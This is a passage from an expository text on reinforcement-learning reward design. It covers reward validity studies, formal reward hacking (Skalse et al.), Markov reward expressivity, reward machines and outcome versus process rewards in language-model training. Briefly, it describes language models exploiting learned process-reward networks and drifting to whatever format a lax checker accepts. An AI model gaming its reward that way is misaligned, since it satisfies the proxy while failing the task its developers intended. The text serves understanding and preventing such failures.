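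Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards by value iteration, which tests whether a reward is correct separately from how well an agent learns from it. They called a reward valid for a given placement of food and water if its optimal policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the optimal policy of the unshaped reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners, so 53% failed to describe the task in that placement.

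One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each looks sensible, but together they can favor an agent that never eats. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the harder placement on the small grid, and every move succeeds. An agent that heads for the food whenever it isn't thirsty, and for the water whenever it is, spends about 23% of its steps without hunger. It also spends many steps walking back thirsty, and its average reward is about −0.08 per step. An agent that stays at the water and drinks averages at least 0.18.

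The participant had ranked the four states from best to worst and chosen numbers to match, and 83% of participants reasoned similarly. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Overlooking this is also what made the bicycle go in circles.

The second fault was overfitting, where a reward works better than an alternative for one learner but worse for learners in general. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid at least in the easier placement. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards, using three standard algorithms based on neural networks. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if a discarded one beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes under any of the three algorithms. Fifteen participants (68%) had submitted an overfitted reward. With one of the algorithms, one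 participant's discarded reward scored 138,092, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

The 68% is a loose estimate. The required margin is only four steps per 200-step episode, and each discarded reward had three chances to reach it. The test also left out the participants' own algorithms, so it doesn't show that the submitted rewards suited those algorithms any better.

Their computer experiments give firmer evidence. They trained Q-learners on 5,196 rewards, once with a step size of 0.05 and once with 0.25, and ranked the rewards by the agents' success each time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the discount factor gave similarly low correlations, though this can also change which policy is optimal. They then compared four algorithms on 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in easy placements. The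 highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25, between PPO and A2C. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the unshaped one.

### Policies below the best

A reward's policy ordering is its ranking of all policies by expected return. Correctness determines only which policies rank first, and the corridor shows how much the rest of the ordering can vary. The agent starts in cell 1 with γ = 0.9, and we compare two bad policies. The "wanderer" moves right with probability 0.4 and left with probability 0.6 in every cell. The "shuttler" moves right in cells 1 to 3 but left in cell 4, so it goes back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever.

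| Policy | Goal reward | Step penalty | Left-move penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.729 | −3.44 | 0 |
| Wanderer | 0.150 | −8.65 | −5.19 |
| Shuttler | 0 | −10 | −3.84 |

"Always right" is the only optimal policy in all three columns. Under the goal reward, the wanderer scores higher than the shuttler because it eventually reaches the goal. Under the left-move penalty, the shuttler scores higher. It first moves left after three right moves, then at every second step, so its return is −(0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷ + ...) = −0.729/0.19 = −3.84. The wanderer moves left more often and incurs a larger total penalty, although it reaches the goal. A learner that switches from the wanderer to the shuttler therefore improves its return under the left-move penalty but no longer reaches the goal.

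Penalties for wrong moves can take any positive values in a correct reward, so correct rewards can disagree widely about everything except the optimum.

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return from the start state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it cannot cause such a disagreement, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. With potentials of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the four cells and 0 at the goal, the first column becomes 0.529, −0.050 and −0.2. If the start is random, every return falls by the average potential of the starting states. The step penalty combines shaping with a scaling by 9, so each number in its column is 10 less than nine times the goal-reward return, and the order of the policies stays the same.

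### When raising one return can lower another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study what can go wrong when a designer trains an agent on a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has the higher return under one reward and the lower return under the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

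where J is the expected return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement under the proxy can make the true return worse. The goal reward and the left-move penalty are a hackable pair, with the wanderer and the shuttler as the two policies.

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It receives a fixed reward for each room it cleans, and a policy is a choice of which rooms to clean.

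| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable |

In the second row, cleaning only the attic earns more under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but less under the true reward. In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more under the proxy than cleaning the kitchen, but less under the true reward (2.5 against 3).

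In the last row, cleaning all three rooms is the only optimal policy under both rewards. A robot that follows the proxy reward would make the right choice if it had time to clean every room. If its battery lasted only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it would choose wrongly.

Unhackable pairs become much rarer when policies can be random. For example, the pair in the first row becomes hackable if the robot can decide by chance whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic returns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time returns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

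Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule in finite MDPs. Over all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem includes both.

This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by discounted visit counts like those Abel and colleagues used. With S states and A actions, small changes to a random policy can shift these counts in S(A − 1) independent directions. If the returns under two reward functions do not increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

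The corridor has four such directions. A reward on state-action pairs has eight numbers, so it can change in the four remaining dimensions without affecting the comparison of any two policies. Varying the four potentials produces all of these changes. Shaping and positive scaling therefore produce exactly the rewards that share the goal reward's full ordering, and every other correct reward forms a hackable pair with the goal reward.

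The theorem still holds when we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, such as the set of deterministic policies, where every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if no learner would come across it. Tabular Q-learning with enough exploration still learns to go right under the left-move penalty. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible path of learning, but it doesn't imply that a given learner will fail.

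### One reward for the task and one for the learner

Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and measures success. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the step size, which the designer may tune freely. A fair comparison of two algorithms uses the first version to score both.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing the task reward without shaping and putting any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the agent is gaining shaped reward while doing worse on the task.

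Knox also describes a way to test a task reward's ordering without computing an optimal policy. The designer picks two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way and compares their returns. For example, everyone agrees that a self-driving car should stay parked rather than drive well until it crashes halfway. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return.

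Keeping the rewards apart matters more as agents improve. The bird's bonus for unfamiliar actions was useful because the bird couldn't see the worm. A bird that could see it wouldn't need the bonus, and might neglect the worms because the bonus puts so much weight on variety. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports this kind of change in agents trained on faulty rewards. Past a certain level of capability, their behaviour shifted suddenly and the true reward fell sharply.

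The experiments with thirst and worms show that a limited agent can earn more of the true reward by pursuing a different reward. But Singh and colleagues needed the fitness measure to pick the best of their 3,240 rewards, and Sorg and colleagues needed the count of worms to set the weight of the bonus. A designer who replaces the learner has to repeat the search and needs the original measure to guide it.

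## Two-state tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

A designer can always write a reward that makes one chosen deterministic policy the only optimal one. But a designer may instead want, for example, two policies to be equally good and better than all the others. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks of this kind, even with only two states and two actions. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state, like every reward in the cases so far.

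They fix the environment, including γ, and consider three ways to define a task:

- A set of acceptable policies.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. A designer who wants the agent to reach a goal could add that standing still is better than walking into a fire.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed length. A designer could rank a safe arrival within 30 steps above a late one.

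A reward expresses the task if the returns from the start state agree with everything the designer specified. For each of the three definitions, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

### Different colours in two rooms

In the main example, the agent alternates between two states whatever it does. The agent could be a robot that moves back and forth between a hall and a kitchen, starting in the hall, and shows a red or blue light in each room. Of the four deterministic policies, the designer accepts the two that show different colours in the two rooms: red–blue (red in the hall, blue in the kitchen) and blue–red. Red–red and blue–blue are unacceptable.

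Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. An optimal policy must choose an action with the largest Q* in every state it visits, because any other choice lowers its return. Both policies visit the hall and the kitchen, and in each room one shows red and the other blue, so the two colours have the same Q* there. By the Bellman equation, any policy that always picks an action with the largest Q* is optimal, so red–red and blue–blue are optimal too.

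We can also see this from the returns. Let h(a) be the reward for showing colour a in the hall and k(b) the reward for showing colour b in the kitchen. The robot is in the hall at every second step, so its return is

J(a, b) = (h(a) + γk(b)) / (1 − γ²)

Each of the four rewards appears once among the acceptable policies and once among the unacceptable ones, which gives

J(red, blue) + J(blue, red) = J(red, red) + J(blue, blue)

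If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward can express the task, even under the looser "range" standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in return. The same sum over two-step runs shows that no reward ranks the two-coloured runs above the single-coloured ones.

The four policies form 15 possible non-empty sets, and we can check them all.

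| Acceptable policies | Number of sets | All equally good and better than the rest | Each better than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two that agree in one room | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two that differ in both rooms | 2 | No | No |
| Three policies | 4 | No | Yes |
| All four | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Abel and colleagues use a set of three acceptable policies to separate the two standards. Suppose the designer rejects only blue–blue. With a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue, and γ = 0.9, red–red has a return of 10, red–blue 5.26, blue–red 4.74 and blue–blue 0. The three acceptable policies all have higher returns than blue–blue, but no reward can also make their returns equal, because the equation above would then give blue–blue the same return.

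A more natural task with this problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. If random slips can take the agent to every cell, any reward that makes the four single-direction policies optimal must make all four directions equally good in every cell. Every policy is then optimal, including those that change direction from cell to cell.

### A state the agent never visits

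The second example is inexpressible for a different reason. Exactly one policy is acceptable, but another differs from it only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies have the same return from the start under any reward, so no reward can make the acceptable one better.

This is consistent with the earlier construction, which makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, because that construction uses a stricter definition of optimality. The stricter definition requires a policy to be optimal from every state, while Abel and colleagues compare returns only from the start state. The second example no longer works under the stricter definition, or if the agent has some chance of starting in each state.

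No step-by-step reward can express the coloured-lights task under either definition. This doesn't contradict the construction, which makes one policy optimal at a time. A designer who would accept either colour scheme can choose red–blue and penalise everything else. The impossibility matters only to a designer who needs a reward that makes both schemes equally good, perhaps so that several robots don't all choose the same one.

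### How a linear program finds the conflict

Abel and colleagues' linear program compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and on the way it must enter the acceptable set. The last policy before it enters is a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the original policy and worse than every acceptable one, so the original policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

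For the coloured lights, the program looks for four rewards and the largest possible margin ε. We can drop the common factor 1/(1 − γ²) and write d for γ(k(blue) − k(red)). Its constraints then become:

- h(red) − h(blue) = −d, so that the two acceptable policies tie.
- ε ≤ d, so that red–blue beats red–red.
- ε ≤ h(red) − h(blue) = −d, so that red–blue beats blue–blue.

Adding the last two gives 2ε ≤ 0. The largest margin is zero, and the program reports that no reward exists.

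Abel and colleagues give a running time that grows as N³ for an ordering of policies with N comparisons. This is polynomial in the length of the designer's list, but the list can be very long. Ranking all 65,536 deterministic policies in the three-by-three grid would take almost as many comparisons. The efficient method also requires that rewards can take any value. If the designer may use only a fixed finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

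A designer can combine the constraints from several environments into one program, but a task that has a reward in each environment may have none that works in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, one action stays in the current state and the other switches states, and the two actions swap effects between environments. With rewards on states alone, the designer would have to make the first state better than the second in one environment and worse in the other. A reward on state-action pairs avoids this conflict because it can penalise the wrong action directly.

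### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how many tasks have a correct reward. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. Under nearly every setting, some sets had no correct reward. More sets had one under the range standard than under the equal standard, and the share that did fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more varied. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

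An environment of this size, with four states and three actions in each, has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. If every policy reaches all four states, a reward can make exactly the two policies in a pair optimal only if they differ in a single state. Otherwise, a policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest would also be optimal. Only 324 pairs, or 10%, differ in a single state.

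Under the equal standard, a set of policies of any size can have a correct reward only if it contains every combination of the actions allowed in each state. Three actions have seven non-empty subsets, so with four states there are 7⁴ = 2,401 such sets. There are 2⁸¹ − 1 non-empty sets in total, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a set drawn uniformly at random almost never has a correct reward. But all 81 single policies have one, and so does any task made up of separate rules for each state. The share of random sets that have no correct reward is therefore poor evidence about the tasks designers want.

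### Why no added reward helps

If no step-by-step reward can express a task, adding potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If a shaped reward expressed the task, the same reward without shaping would express it too.

Adding any other F that depends only on the latest transition fails for the coloured lights too, because R + F is itself a Markov reward and the equation between the four returns still holds. The robot's problem is missing information, since a reward for the colour in the kitchen can't depend on the colour in the hall.

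### Adding memory

The simplest remedy is to include the last colour in the state. The designer can then give −1 for repeating a colour and 0 for changing it. Either colour is optimal at the first step, and only a change is optimal after that, so the two intended colour schemes are the only optimal ones. At γ = 0.9, each has a return of 0, while red–red and blue–blue each have a return of −(0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = −9.

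Adding the last colour to the state turns two states into five, the starting state plus each combination of room and last colour. The number of states grows quickly when the task depends on more of the past. Remembering the last ten choices between two actions multiplies it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A reward machine stores only the part of the past that matters. It has a few internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward that depends on the move. For the lights, it needs three internal states, "no colour yet", "last colour red" and "last colour blue". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a longer task in a simulated office, where the agent earns 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks in the right order. Q-learning works as usual if the learner's state includes both its position and the machine's internal state.

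A standard reward machine also needs a labelling function, which detects events such as "the agent has picked up the coffee" and passes them to the machine. Someone has to write both the function and the machine, or have a program learn them. In the learning method that *FORM* (2025) examines, the number of candidate rules for a machine with u states is proportional to (u − 1)(u − 2). This product rises from 12 for five states to 342 for 20, which makes large machines hard to learn.

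### Two rewards with lower limits

Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) keeps the original states but gives the agent several rewards at once. A policy is acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a set minimum. For the lights, red earns 0 under both rewards, while blue earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second. With γ = 0.9, the return must be at least 2 under the first reward and at least −8 under the second.

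| Policy | First return (at least 2) | Second return (at least −8) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–red | 0 | 0 | No |
| Red–blue | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Blue–red | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Blue–blue | 10 | −10 | No |

The two limits together require a moderate amount of blue. A single reward can't express that requirement, because maximising the reward always favours either more blue or less.

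Miura proves that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted visit counts as an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. The proof represents each policy's visit counts as a point. The points for all policies form a region, and those for deterministic policies are its corners. A flat cut can therefore separate any corner from the others, and each reward, together with its minimum, defines one cut.

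Random policies are not corners, and the example's limits can wrongly accept them. A robot that tosses a coin in each room to choose its colour has returns of 5 and −5, so it meets both limits, although it repeats the previous colour half the time. Its visit counts are the average of those of red–blue and blue–red, and any set of linear limits that accepts those two also accepts their average. The remedy therefore works only if the agent must choose deterministically. The designer also needs a learning algorithm that handles minimum returns, since ordinary Q-learning maximises a single return.

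### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward captures the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

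- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a cycle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the event.

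The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that some utility function u represents the preferences. The fifth gives u the form of a discounted return:

u(event followed by history) = r(event) + γ(event) · u(history)

The coloured-lights task violates the fifth axiom, under which an earlier event can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. The designer prefers blue in the kitchen after red in the hall, and red in the kitchen after blue in the hall. The unvisited-state task conflicts with an earlier assumption made by Bowling and colleagues, that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories.

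Their analysis supports the best argument for the hypothesis, that the designer may choose what to record. The first four axioms alone are enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history, in which each event's reward is the change it makes in u. The designer can make this reward Markov by including the relevant part of the history, such as the last colour, in the state. On this view, the two-state example shows that the state description was too coarse, and a single number is still enough.

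The same remedy works for some attitudes to risk. Suppose chance first gives the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If the designer scores a policy by its expected total minus more than two points per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. A policy can follow this plan only if the state includes the first number.

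The strongest objections concern goals that violate the first four axioms, where more memory does not help. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a robot should do as much work as possible while using at most one unit of energy on average. Plan A does one unit of work with one unit of energy, and plan B does three with two. Only A is within the limit, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose the robot first tosses a coin, does nothing if it lands heads, and follows the plan if it lands tails. Plan B then averages 1.5 units of work for one unit of energy, which is within the limit, while A averages only 0.5 units of work, so the designer now prefers B. Such energy budgets are common in engineering, and it's hard to call them irrational.

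In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Someone may have no view on how much justice is worth a given amount of happiness, which is different from being indifferent between them, but a numerical reward forces a comparison. Abel et al. still regard the reward hypothesis as a useful guide, and recommend that designers know what they give up when they write a reward.

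Other ways to specify goals also have gaps. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them by the policy orderings they can express. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more. Linear temporal logic, which states goals as formulas such as "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the fire", can express some orderings that reward machines can't. But a formula is only true or false of each run, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies strictly from best to worst. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can, in general, efficiently optimise the policy orderings that the most expressive methods allow. One method that combines many rewards needs a separate reward for every possible transition to reach its full expressive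 power, which means 576 rewards for a grid with 12 cells and four actions.

They judge each method by which complete policy orderings it can express, arguing that learners often stop short of the optimum. This test is much stricter than making one intended policy optimal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that expressive power is only one way to compare such methods, and that much of the history of rewards has more to do with computation. Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, and therefore with most existing algorithms for planning and learning.

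## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

The robot with the coloured lights needed extra memory because its state left out the last colour. A language model needs no extra memory because its state is all the text so far. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one more token. Transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

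### A tree of possible answers

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, a single question has about 10^5000 states. The environment is finite, so the theorems about optimal policies apply, but no computer could store a table with a value for each state.

The model can reach a given text only by writing its tokens in order, so the states form a tree, with the question at the root and the complete answers at the leaves. The model can't return to an earlier state, so it can't go in circles as the bicycle did. It can still pad its answer if each step earns a bonus, a risk that Wang and colleagues note for any task that ends.

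An outcome reward scores only the final answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, while a process reward scores intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but uninformative about which steps helped. Process rewards often come from a second neural network, which can be biased and which the language model may learn to exploit.

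Under the outcome reward, without discounting, a policy's expected return is its probability of answering correctly. Every policy that writes only correct answers is therefore optimal, whether those answers are short or long, tidy or rambling.

These ties can visibly change a model's behavior. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small language models on mathematics problems with a checker that accepted either a boxed answer or the last number in an unboxed one. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers, since both formats earned the same reward. A strict checker stopped the drift without lowering accuracy.

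### How a reference model breaks the tie

Designers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the designer chooses the policy π to maximise

the expected reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

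KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero if π matches the reference model and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the optimum, define a new distribution over answers:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

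r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal distribution over answers.

Suppose the reference model gives one of three answers. A and B are correct, and C is wrong.

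| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 62.3% | 74.995% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 20.8% | 24.998% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 16.9% | 0.007% |

A stays three times as likely as B at every β, because the factor exp(1/β) multiplies both. Wrong answers keep some probability, so the optimum is not quite a perfect policy. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the perfect policy that keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, here 75% and 25%.

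### Rewards with the same penalised optimum

Adding a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so π* doesn't change. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this equivalence in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method that trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

The converse also holds if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. If two rewards share an optimum for the same β, then by the formula for r they can differ only in the β log Z term, which depends on the prompt alone.

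The set of reward functions that share an optimal policy is much smaller with the penalty than without it. Without the penalty, the perfect policies remain optimal when the reward for answer C falls from 0 to −1. With β = 0.5, the same change cuts the optimal policy's probability of giving C from 16.9% to 2.7%. Doubling every reward also changes the optimal policy, because it has the same effect as halving β.

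The objective depends on step rewards only through their total over a complete answer. Adding a step reward therefore preserves the penalised optimum if and only if its total is the same for every complete answer to the same prompt. Potential-based shaping meets this condition when γ = 1 and the potential is zero at the end, because the total is then −Φ(x) for every answer to prompt x.

In a tree, only potential-based step rewards give every complete answer the same total. If that total is c, we can define the potential of a partial text as the step rewards collected so far minus c. Each step reward is then the potential after the step minus the potential before it, and the potential of a complete answer is c − c = 0.

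The same construction turns any step reward into a difference between potentials, because each text has only one history. Showing that a process reward has this form therefore does not prove that it preserves a language model's optimal policy. To guarantee this, the final potential must also be the same for every complete answer, for example zero.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* uses a score for reasoning quality as the potential and claims that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But it sets the question's potential to zero, so the bonuses add up to the final response's score. If they are added to the outcome reward, two correct responses with different scores no longer receive the same total reward.

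*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the shaping theorem for potentials that depend on the whole history, with the usual conditions on the discount and the final potential. *SHAPE* (2026) cites the 1999 theorem, which assumes a fixed discount, but uses a discount that varies with length, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Three steps with a known chance of success

A natural potential is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer given the text so far. Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 9 pencils, and the question is how many remain. The model writes three steps: a plan, a product and a subtraction. Before the first step, its probability of reaching a correct answer is 0.5.

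In the first answer, the model plans to multiply, which raises the chance of a correct final answer to 0.8. It then calculates 48, which raises the chance to 0.95, and finishes with 39. In the second, it makes the same plan but writes 46 for the product. The chance falls to 0.2 rather than 0 because the model might still correct the mistake, but it finishes with 37. In the third, it starts by adding 4 and 12, which lowers the chance to 0.2. It then corrects itself and calculates 48, which raises the chance to 0.9, and finishes with 39.

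The potential is zero at the end of every answer, and the outcome reward arrives with the last step.

| Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slip in the product | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bad plan, then corrected | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last step of the first answer, for example, earns 1 + 0 − 0.95 = 0.05. Each answer's step rewards add up to its outcome reward minus 0.5, so the two correct answers still tie. The step rewards also show where the mistakes are. The good plan earns 0.30 whether or not the model slips afterwards, and the slip earns −0.60.

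If the designer instead leaves the final potential at 1 for a correct answer, the totals for correct answers rise to 1.5, while the total for the wrong answer stays at −0.5. The difference doubles, which has the same effect as halving β.

These probabilities are the current model's chances of success. The optimal value V*, the chance of success if the rest of the answer is written perfectly, would be much less useful. It is 1 for almost every partial answer with enough room left, because a perfect writer could notice the mistake and recover from almost any bad start. But the current model's chances change during training, and the designer has to estimate them.

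### Training on outcomes alone

DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) is the best-known model trained on checkable final answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Singh and colleagues cite the DeepSeek-R1 paper as one of the works that made this kind of training standard.

A widely used algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Each answer's advantage is

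(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

and the algorithm gives this advantage to every token of the answer. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which cancels any reward that depends only on the prompt. If the designer sums the step rewards into one number per answer, potential-based shaping with a zero final potential adds the same −Φ(x) to every answer to prompt x. The subtraction cancels this term, so the update is the same as without shaping. Shaping can help GRPO only if different steps of one answer get different credit.

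Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward by 2 when half the group's answers are correct, by 2.3 when a quarter are, and by 3 when an eighth are. The strength of the reward relative to the penalty therefore varies between prompts and changes as the model improves, so GRPO with a reference penalty doesn't maximise the objective above for any single β.

### Process rewards at equal cost

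Singh and colleagues made the most careful comparison, with 1,668 training runs on six small models. To compute the process reward, they estimated the chance of success much as in the pencil example. They cut each solution at five points, had the model write k continuations from each cut, and counted how many reached the right answer. They then credited each segment with the change in this estimate.

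With k = 4, the continuations used 91% of all the tokens the model generated. The same number of tokens was enough for 584 updates with outcome-only GRPO but only 50 with the process reward. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the process reward than with outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates, but much less accurate after generating the same number of tokens.

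| Continuations per cut | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

These figures come from twelve pairs of runs, and outcome-only training did better in every pair. Larger models, up to four billion parameters, showed similar deficits at equal token counts with k = 4. The result is strong evidence against this way of estimating progress, but it is less informative about process rewards that take almost no compute.

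Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested a process reward that is easy to compute. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a deduction for very long answers.

| Weight on process and outcome | Test accuracy |
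|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 57.40% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 49.30% |
| No training | 33.13% |

The ten-point lead is large, but each figure comes from a single training run. The two rewards also define different tasks. A correct answer reached by an unusual route might match one step in three and earn 0.33, while a wrong answer with three matching steps out of four earns 0.75. This process reward is not potential-based shaping, and it gives the learner information from the worked solutions that the outcome reward does not provide.

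The process-only model's reasoning was no better either. Palandye and colleagues examined 45 questions more closely and found that only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the outcome-only model. The process-only model's solutions were also the furthest from the reference length, which contradicts the paper's abstract.

*PRPO* (2026) combines a learned process score with the outcome and reports consistent gains over GRPO on mathematics problems. It also gives a hypothesis for why training on process scores alone may collapse, but states that its proof is incomplete.

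### Paying for a tool call by what it changes

Several papers from 2026 cite the shaping theorem but use signals that are easier to compute. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. A crop may reveal the detail the model needs, make no difference, or mislead the model.

The model gives a short answer just before the tool call and another after it has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The call's value is the second score minus the first, so a crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one has a value of 2. A second rule, called routing, determines which parts of the text receive the advantage from the final answer. For example, if the model was already right without the tool, the tool call gets no credit for the correct answer.

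Feng and colleagues tested this on twelve sets of image questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It averaged 68.1%, against 63.7% for the best earlier model of the same kind. On five of the sets, they also removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.0% |
| Without routing | 70.0% |
| Sum of the two scores instead of the difference | 67.5% |

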